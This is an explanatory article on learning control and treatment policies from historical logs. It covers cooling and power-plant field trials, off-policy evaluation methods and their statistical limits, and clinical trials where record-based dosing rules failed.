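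So they ran an experiment in which a program changed each fan speed and valve position by a small random amount every 30 seconds for three hours, within a range that past data suggested was safe. They fitted a linear model to the results and two more models to other data for comparison. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. Every 30 seconds, the software used the model to forecast the effects of possible settings and applied the best ones.

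| Data used to fit the model | Share of readings close to target | Average cost for those readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| 1 week of ordinary logs | 77.2% | 117.9 |
| 3 hours under a learning controller that did not explore | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The cost combines fan power and water use in arbitrary units. The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the experiment, but the resulting controller had a higher cost and was on target less often. The third model led to the highest cost. Its data came from a controller that always applied the settings it currently estimated to be best, so the data covered a wider range than the old logs, but the controller never deliberately tried alternatives.

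The gap between the first two models is less certain than it looks in the table. Each ran for only one day, the water temperatures differed, and their average costs over all readings were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. But the first model was cheaper in each of the four combinations of water temperature and server load that Lazic and colleagues compared. The model from ordinary logs was the worse controller, though it still kept the floor close to target most of the time.

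They also compared one day of control using the experimental model with a week of the existing controllers. When both aimed for the same air temperatures, the new system's cost score was 18% lower, but it saved only an estimated 6% in money. The score was a simplified formula that the software could optimize easily, and it overstated the financial benefit to the data centre's owner. A version that directly controlled the temperature at the servers saved about 9% in money.

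### Two chiller plants

The old logs were again the main obstacle in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed account of a learning controller in commercial buildings. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane tested the controller at a university's chiller plant and at a second site serving a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the software chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, to minimize energy use within the building managers' limits.

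The team had less than a year of logs from the existing controller, which followed a fixed set of rules. Because the rules always gave the same response, many settings hardly changed in the data. The first models predicted energy use well from the weather, the load and other readings, but their predictions didn't change when the team altered the settings. The prediction error was low despite this flaw because the settings were almost constant in the test data too. A controller can't use such a model to choose between settings.

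Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing the model's response to individual changes. They took one moment at a time from the logs, raised or lowered a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5°F in the model's input, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. They compiled a few dozen expected relationships from engineering knowledge and comparisons within the logs. For example, in similar weather, running two chillers instead of one used more energy at a cooling load of 200 tons and less at 800 tons.

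These tests became the main criterion for putting a new model into use. To pass them, the team cut the model's inputs from 176 sensor readings to 50, sometimes accepting a higher prediction error. The model still hadn't learned how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the team discarded the old controller's logs and trained only on data from the new system's own operation, which included deliberate exploration about 5% of the time. The discarded logs held roughly ten times as much data.

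The live comparison lasted three months at each site, with the old and new controllers running on alternate days. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new system used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned the old rules before the trial, so savings at a typical plant might be larger. But the trials took place as summer turned to autumn, and the system saved more in cool weather and at low loads, so savings in a hot summer might be smaller.

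The system needed many repairs. Building managers had never had to write down every limit they worked to, and the team ended up with 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting conditions. When some of these conflicted and left the software with no permitted action, the old rules took over again. Other limits kept the new controller from taking energy-saving actions that the old one could take, so engineers loosened them by hand. Engineers also wrote the rules for how many chillers to run, because a chiller had to stay on or off for two hours and the learned model covered only the next 15 minutes.

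So this success provides little support for learning a policy from logs alone. The team retrained the model every day on the results of its own actions, and engineers corrected it throughout. The team also couldn't tell how much each correction had helped, because that would have required running different versions long enough to compare them in similar weather.

### Coal-fired power stations

Four coal-fired power stations in China provide a more favourable case for logs. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on one to two years of records from each plant, with no experiments during training. Their system recommends settings for air valves, fans and coal feeders, and the operators apply them. The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 80% and the reduction of nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants, at 20%.

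Zhan and colleagues fitted a simulator to the logs and used it to supply extra training data. They discarded a simulated step if small changes to its inputs caused large changes in the prediction. They reduced the reward for any remaining step whose combination of conditions and settings was rare in the logs. The policy could therefore depart from the operators' habits, but mainly where the logs contained similar cases.

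Zhan and colleagues report six live tests at two of the plants, each lasting between one and about two hours. The largest rise in efficiency during each test was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, while nitrogen oxides fell from about 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre. They calculate that even a 0.5% gain at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

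These tests are much weaker evidence than the chiller trials. The tests had no comparison periods in which operators worked without the advice. Efficiency also fluctuates, so its highest value over an hour will usually be above its first value even if nothing has improved. Exhaust gas temperatures also fell, as they should when combustion improves, so a real short-term gain is plausible. But six short tests can't show whether the plants burned less coal over a year.

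### Drifting sensors, new feedstock and overrides

Plants also change in ways that make old logs misleading. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up on their heat exchangers, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Zhan and colleagues left out very old records because the boilers had since deteriorated, and designed their system so that engineers could retrain it every few months.

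Sensors drift too. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer in the pipe the chiller fed, so the learned controller set the chiller to 47°F to deliver water at the 45°F limit. This was correct as long as the error lasted. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer overnight, the same setting would deliver water 2°F over the limit until the controller learned the new relation. The team saw sudden jumps in the data after such recalibrations.

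Raw materials can act as confounders, as the impurity does in Box's example and as coal can in a power station. Coal's chemical composition affects how it burns, but the stations' sensors can't measure it, so DeepThermal relies on staff to type it in. If operators know that a delivery is poor and adjust the valves, but nobody enters the new composition, then in the logs those valve positions will coincide with poor combustion. A policy could then learn to avoid the settings that suit that coal.

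Unrecorded overrides cause a different error, because the equipment may not have carried out the action in the log. In the chiller plants, the building's safety software could change a command before passing it on. Suppose a heater has a gain of 2, but in a random half of the records an operator blocked the requested change and the log still shows the request. An analyst would estimate a gain of 1, even if the requests were chosen at random. The error is harder to predict if operators intervene mostly during emergencies, because the overrides then also depend on the disturbances. Recording the actual valve position and the time of each switch to manual control would prevent much of this error.

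### Do newer algorithms solve the problem?

Researchers have built simulated tests that imitate the poor data from real plants. The first version, *NeoRL*, is based on the observation that safety rules usually forbid wide exploration, so real logs cover only a narrow range of actions. In 2025, Gao, Tu and colleagues released a successor, *NeoRL-2*, with tasks modelled on industrial pipelines, nuclear fusion, aircraft and healthcare. The tasks include delays, outside disturbances and safety limits, and some of the data come from the kind of feedback controller that plants use.

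Since the tasks are simulated, researchers can run each learned policy and measure its performance. Gao and colleagues found that on most tasks, current offline reinforcement learning algorithms did not significantly outperform the policy that had produced the data, which corresponds to a company's existing controller.

Newer methods have made some progress. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that its method had the best score on four of the seven datasets and the highest total. The strongest earlier method in that comparison was TD3+BC, which rewards a policy partly for imitating the logged actions. Its good result makes sense when the logs contain little information about any other action. But if the data leave an effect undetermined, as they did for the tank at k = 0.8, no algorithm can recover it without an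 added assumption that determines it.

### Why published failures are rare

Few published reports describe learned controllers failing in working plants. The field studies described here mention interruptions, faulty data and repairs, but none reports damaged equipment or a controller that staff had to abandon. Live trials are also uncommon. Luo and colleagues noted in 2022 that most research on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling had stopped at simulation. The exceptions they listed included a single office room, one floor of an office building and the hot-water systems of 20 houses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Luo and colleagues' own work as two live field experiments and distinguishes it from a broad, lasting rollout.

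The companies that built these systems also helped write the reports. Luo's co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, Lazic's worked at Google, and Zhan and colleagues did their research at the technology company JD. Companies have good reasons not to publish a failed trial, since a report could put off customers, expose the firm to claims for lost production, or reveal how a client runs its plant. Many failures may also be too undramatic to write up, because safety systems return control to the old rules and the company quietly ends the trial. Nobody outside these companies knows how many trials there have been, so the published successes can't be used to estimate how often such controllers fail.

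## How well can a policy's results be estimated without running it?

Google's engineers could compare cooling models by letting each one run a server floor for a day. A hospital can't try out an unproven dosing policy as freely, so researchers usually rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's results from records of decisions made under a different policy. Hidden confounders can bias these estimates, but the estimates can also be badly wrong even when the records contain everything the staff knew.

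### Reweighting the patients who followed the policy

Importance sampling extends the weighting from the drug example to a sequence of decisions. A patient's weight is the probability that the target policy would have chosen each recorded action, divided by the probability that the staff would have, multiplied over the T decisions in the stay:

w = [π_target(a₁ | s₁) / π_behaviour(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_target(a_T | s_T) / π_behaviour(a_T | s_T)]

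The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is a patient's total reward. If the logs contain every confounder and have support for the policy, and if the probabilities are right, this estimate is correct on average, even without a model of the disease.

Many learned policies are fixed, meaning they recommend exactly one action in each situation. The numerator of each ratio is then 1 if the clinicians agreed with the policy and 0 if they didn't, so a single disagreement removes the patient from the estimate. If clinicians match a fixed policy with probability 0.8 at each of 20 decisions, about 115 in 10,000 patients (0.8²⁰) will have treatment that matches the policy throughout, and each of them gets a weight of about 87.

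| Chance of a match at each decision | Patients in 10,000 who match for 5 decisions | For 10 decisions | For 20 decisions | Weight of each after 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7,738 | 5,987 | 3,585 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,216 | 8.2 |
| 0.8 | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 313 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,048,576 |

If 21% of those 115 patients died, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's death rate would extend about 7 percentage points either way. The analyst couldn't distinguish a policy that lowers the death rate to 16% from one that leaves it at 21%. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the variance of importance sampling can easily grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

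Chance also affects how many patients match. If 126 patients matched instead of 115, they would stand for about 10,900 patients in a cohort of 10,000. If they all survived and the reward for survival was 100, the estimated value would be 109, which is above the maximum of 100. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, but it introduces a bias that shrinks as the data grow. Researchers used this method to estimate the benefit of the AI Clinician, a well-known sepsis policy. In the 2018 sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, true values had to lie between −100 and 100, and the unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude.

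### How many patients the estimate rests on

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision. A common formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If all 115 matching patients have the same weight, the effective sample size is 115. If one of them has ten times the weight of each of the others, it falls to 72.

Gottesman and colleagues found that, on average, 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had a non-zero weight under their learned sepsis policy. These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Even a fixed policy that always took the clinicians' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout their stays.

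One weighted estimate ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, including the clinicians' own. The patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors were at lower risk to begin with. In principle, the weights correct for this by counting severely ill untreated patients many times over, but they can't if the logs contain almost no such patients.

The effective sample can be small even when the sequence of decisions is short. Rhee's stroke study had two decisions per patient, and its effective sample size was 0.21%, equivalent to about 94 of the 44,894 patients in the cohort. Rhee attributes this mainly to a rare treatment, an anticoagulant without a statin, which 2.5% of patients received. Because the effective sample size was below the 10% minimum Rhee had set for trusting importance sampling, Rhee used another method.

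Analysts can keep more patients in the estimate by softening a fixed policy. In one version that Tang and Wiens describe in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the alternatives. A patient whose treatment differed once from the recommendation keeps a small weight, but the estimate is then for the softened policy rather than the original. Gottesman and colleagues suggest policies that offer several reasonable options, which would make more records usable and leave the final choice to the clinician.

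Hospital researchers also have to estimate the denominator of each ratio, because nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor would have chosen a given dose. Estimating that probability at 1% when it was really 2% doubles the patient's weight. In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that their model of clinicians' choices tended to be least accurate where it gave low probabilities, which produce the large weights. When they applied a standard recalibration, the largest weights increased further.

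Plant engineers often know the controller's rule exactly. But if the rule has no randomness, importance sampling still can't evaluate a policy that departs from it, because the controller had zero probability of taking the actions where the two differ.

### Fitted Q-evaluation, step by step

Importance sampling discards a patient after one disagreement with the policy, even if the other 19 decisions matched. Fitted Q-evaluation, which Le, Voloshin and Yue proposed in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), uses every recorded step. It estimates a Q-function, Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and following the target policy afterwards.

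1. Start with any guess for Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. Take each logged step, with its situation s, action a, reward r and next situation s′. Find the action the target policy would choose in s′, and compute y = r + γ·Q(s′, π_target(s′)). The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, so that later rewards count a little less.
3. Fit a model that predicts y from s and a. This model is the new Q.
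4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about as many times as there are decisions in a long stay.
5. Average Q(s, π_target(s)) over the patients' first situations.

Suppose a policy gives unstable patients a high dose and stable patients a low dose, with two decisions per stay. In the logs, survival is 90% among patients who are stable at the second decision and get a low dose, and 60% among those who are still unstable and get a high dose. The first pass estimates these two rates. Also in the logs, 70% of unstable patients who get a high dose at the first decision become stable by the second. The second pass combines these figures, so the estimated survival of patients who start out unstable is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%.

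The 90% figure can come partly from patients whose first dose the policy would never have chosen. Including them lets the method use more of the data, but it is valid only if the recorded situation contains everything about the past that matters. Patients who needed a high dose to become stable may be frailer than those who were stable all along. If so, fewer than 90% of them will survive and the estimate of 81% will be too high.

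Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. For a single decision, they take the model's average predicted reward under the policy and add a correction, which is the average over patients of w times the difference between actual and predicted reward. If the model predicts 81% survival and the correction is −4 percentage points, the estimate is 77%. The estimate is correct on average in large samples if either the model or the weights are right. Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences of decisions by applying the correction at every step. The method reduces variance when the model predicts well, but very large weights can still magnify any remaining errors.

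### Why the learner's own score is worse

Many learning algorithms build a Q-function while they search for a policy, and a researcher can easily report its average as the policy's value. One such algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, differs from fitted Q-evaluation only in step 2, where it uses the highest Q-value of any action in the next situation instead of the Q-value of the action the policy would choose.

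The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If 25 doses are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the dose with the highest estimate will appear about two points better than it is. The next pass includes those two points in the value of the preceding situation and takes another maximum, which can add more error.

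Across about 450 training runs in Rhee's stroke study, the learner's own values differed from those of fitted Q-evaluation by a factor of 5 to 131. Nobody knows the policies' true values, so this gap only measures how much the two estimates disagree. But Tang and Wiens also found a learner's own values unreliable in a simulator, where they could calculate the true values. The learner's values had a rank correlation below 0.3 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

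### Actions that nobody took

A fitted Q-function estimates a value for every action, but it has to extrapolate for actions outside the support of the logs. If it overestimates the value of an untried dose, a learner that maximizes value will tend to choose that dose, while underestimates do no visible harm. A learner that could experiment would give the dose, get a bad result and correct the estimate. With only the logs, the learner can't make that correction, and an evaluation model fitted to the same logs may make the same error.

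Conservative methods limit this. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the logs. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions similar to those the staff took. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids using the values of unlogged actions during training. Another approach reduces the policy's estimated value by a penalty, which is larger the more the policy differs from the behaviour policy. In one common form, the penalty is infinite if the policy takes an action that the staff never took in that situation.

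These safeguards make a policy easier to evaluate but limit how far it can improve on the staff. They also don't make the policy's own score trustworthy, since Rhee's main algorithm was CQL.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the choice of each treatment. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses, and a separate Q-function selects one. On held-out patients, a doubly robust estimate put the policy's value 0.214 above the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation also gave the policy a higher value.

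Pei and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to clinicians' decisions doesn't guarantee that the logs cover every action the policy selects. The agreement between the two estimators is also weaker support than it seems, because both use the same patients, recorded variables and four-hour intervals. A fault in the records could therefore distort both estimates.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

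Several theorems show that a better algorithm can't solve these problems in general. They give lower bounds on the amount of data any algorithm would need on at least some problems. All of them assume that the data records the full situation, so the difficulties they describe are separate from hidden confounding.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that d known features describe each situation and action, that the true Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those features, and that the logs cover the features as evenly as possible. With only one decision, ordinary regression can estimate a policy's value from a moderate amount of data. With H decisions, the number of samples any algorithm needs can grow in proportion to (d/2)^H, which is about 95 trillion for ten features and 20 decisions.

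Each backward step of the calculation can multiply the error from the step before. If each step multiplied the error by 1.2, 20 steps would multiply it by about 38. Wang and colleagues show that an analyst can avoid this growth if the logged situations and actions are close to those the target policy would produce, or if a much stronger assumption about the Q-functions holds.

More data of the same kind may not help, as Zanette (2020) shows in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. The result applies to processes that continue indefinitely, with a discount factor γ below 1. The learner knows the exact reward and the probabilities of what comes next for every situation and action in the dataset, as if it had infinitely many records of each. The dataset's designer can choose in advance which situations and actions to include. Even so, the dataset may need around (1 / (1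 − γ))^d entries, where d is the number of features. With five features and a discount factor of 0.95, that is 3.2 million. Some of these problems are easy for a learner that can experiment, because it can use each result to decide where to look next, while a fixed dataset has to cover every place where the crucial information might be.

Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that logs can cover every situation a policy could reach and still not be enough to estimate its results. In their example, there are two possible actions and only two candidate Q-functions, and the correct one for every policy is among them. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations, which can be arbitrarily large. The difficulty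 comes from logged situations that no policy would ever reach, which create misleading correlations with those that matter. Foster and colleagues also prove a similar but slightly weaker result for logs that come entirely from real policies.

Guarantees for methods like fitted Q-iteration usually need a further assumption called completeness. It requires that when the algorithm updates any function its model can represent, the model can represent the result too. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a more flexible model can violate this assumption more severely, so using a larger neural network won't necessarily fix the problem.

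These are worst-case results, and real patients or boilers may be much easier to learn about than the examples in the proofs. But the results mean that a large dataset and a good algorithm are not enough to justify trusting an estimate. There must also be an argument that the particular problem has a structure that makes estimation possible, or that the policy stays close to what the staff did.

### Choosing the best of many policies

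Researchers usually train many policies with different settings and report the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose 50 policies are all as good as current practice, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. On average, the policy with the highest estimate will appear about 2.25 standard errors better than it is. The figure is 1.54 for 10 policies and 2.51 for 100.

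If each estimate rested on 115 patients with a death rate of 21%, the standard error would be about 3.8 percentage points. The policy with the best estimate would appear to cut deaths from 21% to about 12.5%, even though none of the 50 policies would reduce deaths. There would also be a 72% chance that at least one policy looked better than current practice by more than 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

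Policies trained on the same records tend to have similar errors, which reduces this bias. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected advantage would fall by half, to about 1.1 standard errors. An error that all the policies share doesn't affect which one wins, but it stays in the winner's score.

Small choices in the analysis can also produce many candidate policies. Gottesman and colleagues assigned each patient's condition to one of 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. Someone who tries several clusterings and keeps the best result has selected among policies, even if the paper describes only one.

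The usual remedy is to evaluate the chosen policy on patients whose data weren't used to train or choose it. Jiang and Li note that importance sampling and doubly robust estimates are no longer guaranteed to be correct on average if the policy depends on the data used to evaluate it. A fresh test set removes the bias from selection, provided the researcher doesn't adjust the policy after seeing the result, but it can't correct a fault that the test records share with the training records.

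### Records divided into time blocks

Hospital staff act when they need to, which may be twice in ten minutes or once in six hours. Most researchers who learn treatment policies from hospital records divide the records into equal blocks, often four hours long, and average what happened in each. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) tested how this affects a policy in live use.

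The study used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which US regulators accept as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin systems. Its version had 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. A reasonably good but imperfect policy controlled the patients' insulin, setting a new infusion rate at irregular intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. This produced 10 million ten-minute steps of data.

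Frost and colleagues prepared these data in several ways. One version kept the real times of the decisions, and another treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision. Binned versions averaged the data over two or four hours. They trained policies on each version, with 50 runs for each combination of algorithm and dataset, and then let the policies control the test patients.

Binning data into blocks of time can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose an analyst uses two-hour blocks, and a patient eats at 12:30 and has their insulin rate raised at 12:40. To avoid giving the policy information from the future, the analyst pairs the average insulin rate from 12:00 to 14:00 with observations from 10:00 to 12:00. In the processed record, insulin then rises before the meal and the rise in blood glucose. Using observations from the same block as the insulin would cause a different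 error, because they would already include some of the insulin's effects. Averaging also turns short bursts of insulin into gradual changes that never happened.

The policies trained with the real decision times performed best. With both CQL and IQL, they substantially outperformed the policy that had generated the data. Treating each ten-minute step as a decision gave worse results, two-hour blocks were worse still, and four-hour blocks were worst. Frost and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on ten-minute decisions learns doses that assume a chance to correct them soon, and so may give too much or too little when the next decision is two hours away.

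Fitted Q-evaluation overestimated the policies trained on binned data. It predicted 1.5-fold to 3-fold improvements over the baseline, but when those policies controlled the simulated patients, they only matched the baseline or did worse. The evaluation used the same binned records as the training, so it relied on the same false sequence of events. On the other two versions of the data, its predictions for CQL and IQL were reasonably accurate.

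This shows that a common way of preparing records can produce a large false gain, but not how often it has done so in hospital studies. The sepsis studies by Gottesman, Pei, Zhiyao Luo and their colleagues all used four-hour intervals. Frost and colleagues tested continuous insulin doses, while many hospital studies use a few dose categories. Frost and colleagues also didn't test importance sampling, and they note that real records, which contain many more measurements, may lose less information when averaged.

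### When random doses look better than expert care

Researchers can compare an estimate with a policy's true results in a simulator, and with hospital records they can at least check whether an estimator gives believable results for policies that should perform badly. Zhiyao Luo and colleagues did this in 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in the whole test set and 12 subgroups, with three rewards and five random seeds. The policies included random doses, no drugs and maximum doses for everyone.

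The table gives some of their results for a reward that penalizes abnormal vital signs and death. Values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' value is the reward their patients actually received, and the others are estimates.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (observed) | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
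| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| DQN, with no safeguard against extrapolation | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Random dosing scored higher than the clinicians and the three conservative algorithms under both weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust method. Under the doubly robust method, giving everyone the maximum dose also scored far higher than the clinicians' care. Under weighted importance sampling, BCQ and the no-drug policy got exactly the same value, which suggests that both values came from the same few patients.

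DQN, a learning algorithm designed for live trial and error, had the best score in both columns of the table, although its choices agreed with the clinicians' far less often than the conservative algorithms' choices did. DQN may have found better treatments, but its score isn't good evidence of that because the estimator also rates random doses above expert care. The best method also changed with the reward. CQL won most often when the reward depended only on survival, while a model that simply imitated clinicians beat every learned policy when the reward used a score of organ failure.

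Zhiyao Luo and colleagues see some promise in the subgroup results. Among patients whose condition was improving quickly but unevenly, CQL scored −1.90 by weighted importance sampling, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the clinicians. But this was one of 12 subgroups, so the result may partly reflect the selection bias described above. On these records, the estimators couldn't reliably distinguish good policies from bad ones.

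### Where the estimates worked

The most favourable results come from Tang and Wiens, who used a simplified sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and eight treatment combinations. They trained 96 policies with different settings, estimated each one's value from a separate set of 10,000 simulated stays, and compared the rankings with the true values.

| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
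|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulator fitted to the logs | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust (weighted, with fitted Q-evaluation) | 0.64 |
| Learner's own values | Below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method did worse than either of the methods it combined. The fitted simulator gave almost every policy a value near zero but still ranked them in a reasonable order. Fitted Q-evaluation was the most accurate but needed the most computing, so Tang and Wiens used importance sampling to pick the 24 most promising policies and fitted Q-evaluation to rank those. The policy they chose this way was as good as or better than the one they chose by running fitted Q-evaluation on all 96.

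The conditions were much more favorable for estimation than those in a hospital. The simulated staff chose treatments completely at random, so every action had support and there was no confounding. Stays lasted at most 20 steps, and the records had no missing values or measurement errors. Some of the 96 policies had also received very little training, which probably made it easier to tell good ones from bad. When Tang and Wiens replaced the random staff with nearly optimal staff who experimented only 10% of the time, the methods generally chose slightly worse policies. Cutting the evaluation data to 500 stays also led to worse choices.

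With each of the four evaluation methods, the five top-ranked policies nearly always included one close to the best of the 96, so a team with a safe way to test five policies could choose them by ranking alone. Deciding whether any of the five should replace existing care is harder, because it depends on the size of the estimates as well as their order. The fitted simulator ranked policies fairly well, but its estimates of their values were badly wrong.

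## What happened when dosing rules drawn from records were tested on patients?

Tang and Wiens could check their estimates against true values because their patients were simulated. With real patients, the nearest equivalent is a randomised trial, which assigns some patients at random to treatment under the new rule. Few policies learned by computer have been tested this way. But doctors have also drawn simpler dosing rules from records, and trials have tested several of those.

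### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Many patients with kidney disease therefore become anaemic, and doctors give them a manufactured version of the hormone called epoetin. The dosing policy is a feedback rule. Staff regularly measure either haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, or haematocrit, the percentage of the blood's volume that red cells take up. They raise the dose if the reading is below a target and lower it if the reading is above.

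Records suggested that a higher haematocrit target would save lives. Ma, Ebben and colleagues (1999), in *Hematocrit Level and Associated Mortality in Hemodialysis Patients*, analysed the records of 75,283 Americans on dialysis. Patients with a haematocrit below 30% had a 12% to 33% higher risk of death than those between 30% and 33%. Earlier, smaller studies had also linked low haematocrit to a higher risk of death.

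The Normal Hematocrit trial, which Besarab, Bolton and colleagues reported in 1998, tested the idea on 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. Doctors aimed for a roughly normal haematocrit of 42% in half of the patients and 30% in the other half. When the investigators stopped the trial early, the normal-target group had had 183 deaths and 19 non-fatal heart attacks, against 150 and 14 in the low-target group, a risk ratio of 1.3. The published confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 1.9, but it was unusually wide because it allowed for repeated looks at the data. Coyne (2012) re-analysed the trial from documents filed with the US drug regulator and put the ordinary 95% interval at 1.06 to 1.56.

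Yet within each group, patients with higher haematocrits died less often, as in the records. An invented example shows how both results can hold. In it, half of the patients in each group respond well to epoetin, and the other half respond poorly because of infections, inflammation or other illnesses.

| Patients | Haematocrit reached, low target | Deaths, low target | Haematocrit reached, high target | Deaths, high target |
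|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond well | 32% | 10% | 42% | 14% |
| Respond poorly | 28% | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| All | 30% | 20% | 38% | 25% |

In both groups, the patients with higher haematocrit die less often because they were healthier to begin with. But the high target raises the death rate for both kinds of patient. An analyst who looked at only one group would wrongly recommend the high target.

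Part of the mistake was treating haematocrit as an action. Doctors choose a dose, and the haematocrit that follows depends on both the dose and the patient's health. Pursuing a high target also had other effects in the trial. The normal-target group received more intravenous iron, their dialysis became less effective, and 39% had a clot in the blood vessel or graft used for dialysis, compared with 29% of the low-target group. Nobody knows how much each of these contributed to the extra deaths.

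*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reported a similar result from CHOIR, a trial in 1,432 patients who weren't yet on dialysis. The trial compared haemoglobin targets of 13.5 and 11.3 grams per decilitre. In the high-target group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalised with heart failure, compared with 97 in the low-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). There were 52 deaths in the high-target group and 36 in the low-target group, a difference that chance could explain. Quality of life was no better with the higher target.

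Szczech and colleagues re-analysed CHOIR in 2008 and found that patients who needed high doses, or who failed to reach their target, had more of these events. The large doses may have caused the harm, but the sickest patients also need the largest doses, so the re-analysis has the same weakness as the original records. Other trials leave the size of the harm uncertain. CREATE, a trial of 603 patients published alongside CHOIR, found no significant difference between a high and a lower target. TREAT, a 2009 trial of a similar drug in 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease, found no overall difference in deaths and heart problems combined, but 101 strokes with the drug against 53 with placebo. None of these trials found the survival benefit expected from the records.

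### Choosing a warfarin dose from genes

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding, and the right dose varies greatly from person to person. Doctors monitor the drug's effect with the INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, report that variants of two genes, *CYP2C9* and *VKORC1*, explain about 40% to 50% of the variation in the dose people need.

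In 2009, the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium fitted dosing formulas to 4,043 past patients who had reached a stable dose, and tested them on another 1,009. Among patients who needed 21 milligrams a week or less, the formula that included genetic data came close to the right dose for 49%, compared with 33% for a formula based only on clinical facts such as age and weight. The study's design excluded patients who bled or never reached a stable dose.

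Two large trials tested gene-based dosing in 2013, with conflicting results. Kimmel, French and colleagues ran COAG in the United States, and Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues ran the EU-PACT warfarin trial in Britain and Sweden.

| | COAG | EU-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,015 | 455 |
| Comparison group's starting doses | Clinical formula without genes | Fixed doses, lower for older patients |
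| Period measured | About 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Time with INR in range, gene-based dosing | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| Time with INR in range, comparison group | 45.4% | 60.3% |

The results of EU-PACT and COAG differ partly because their comparison groups differed. EU-PACT compared doses tailored to genes, age, weight and other clinical facts with standard starting doses, so its gain of 7 percentage points reflects the combined benefit of all that tailoring. COAG tailored doses to clinical facts in both groups and to genes in only one, so it measured only the benefit of adding genetic information, which was zero on average.

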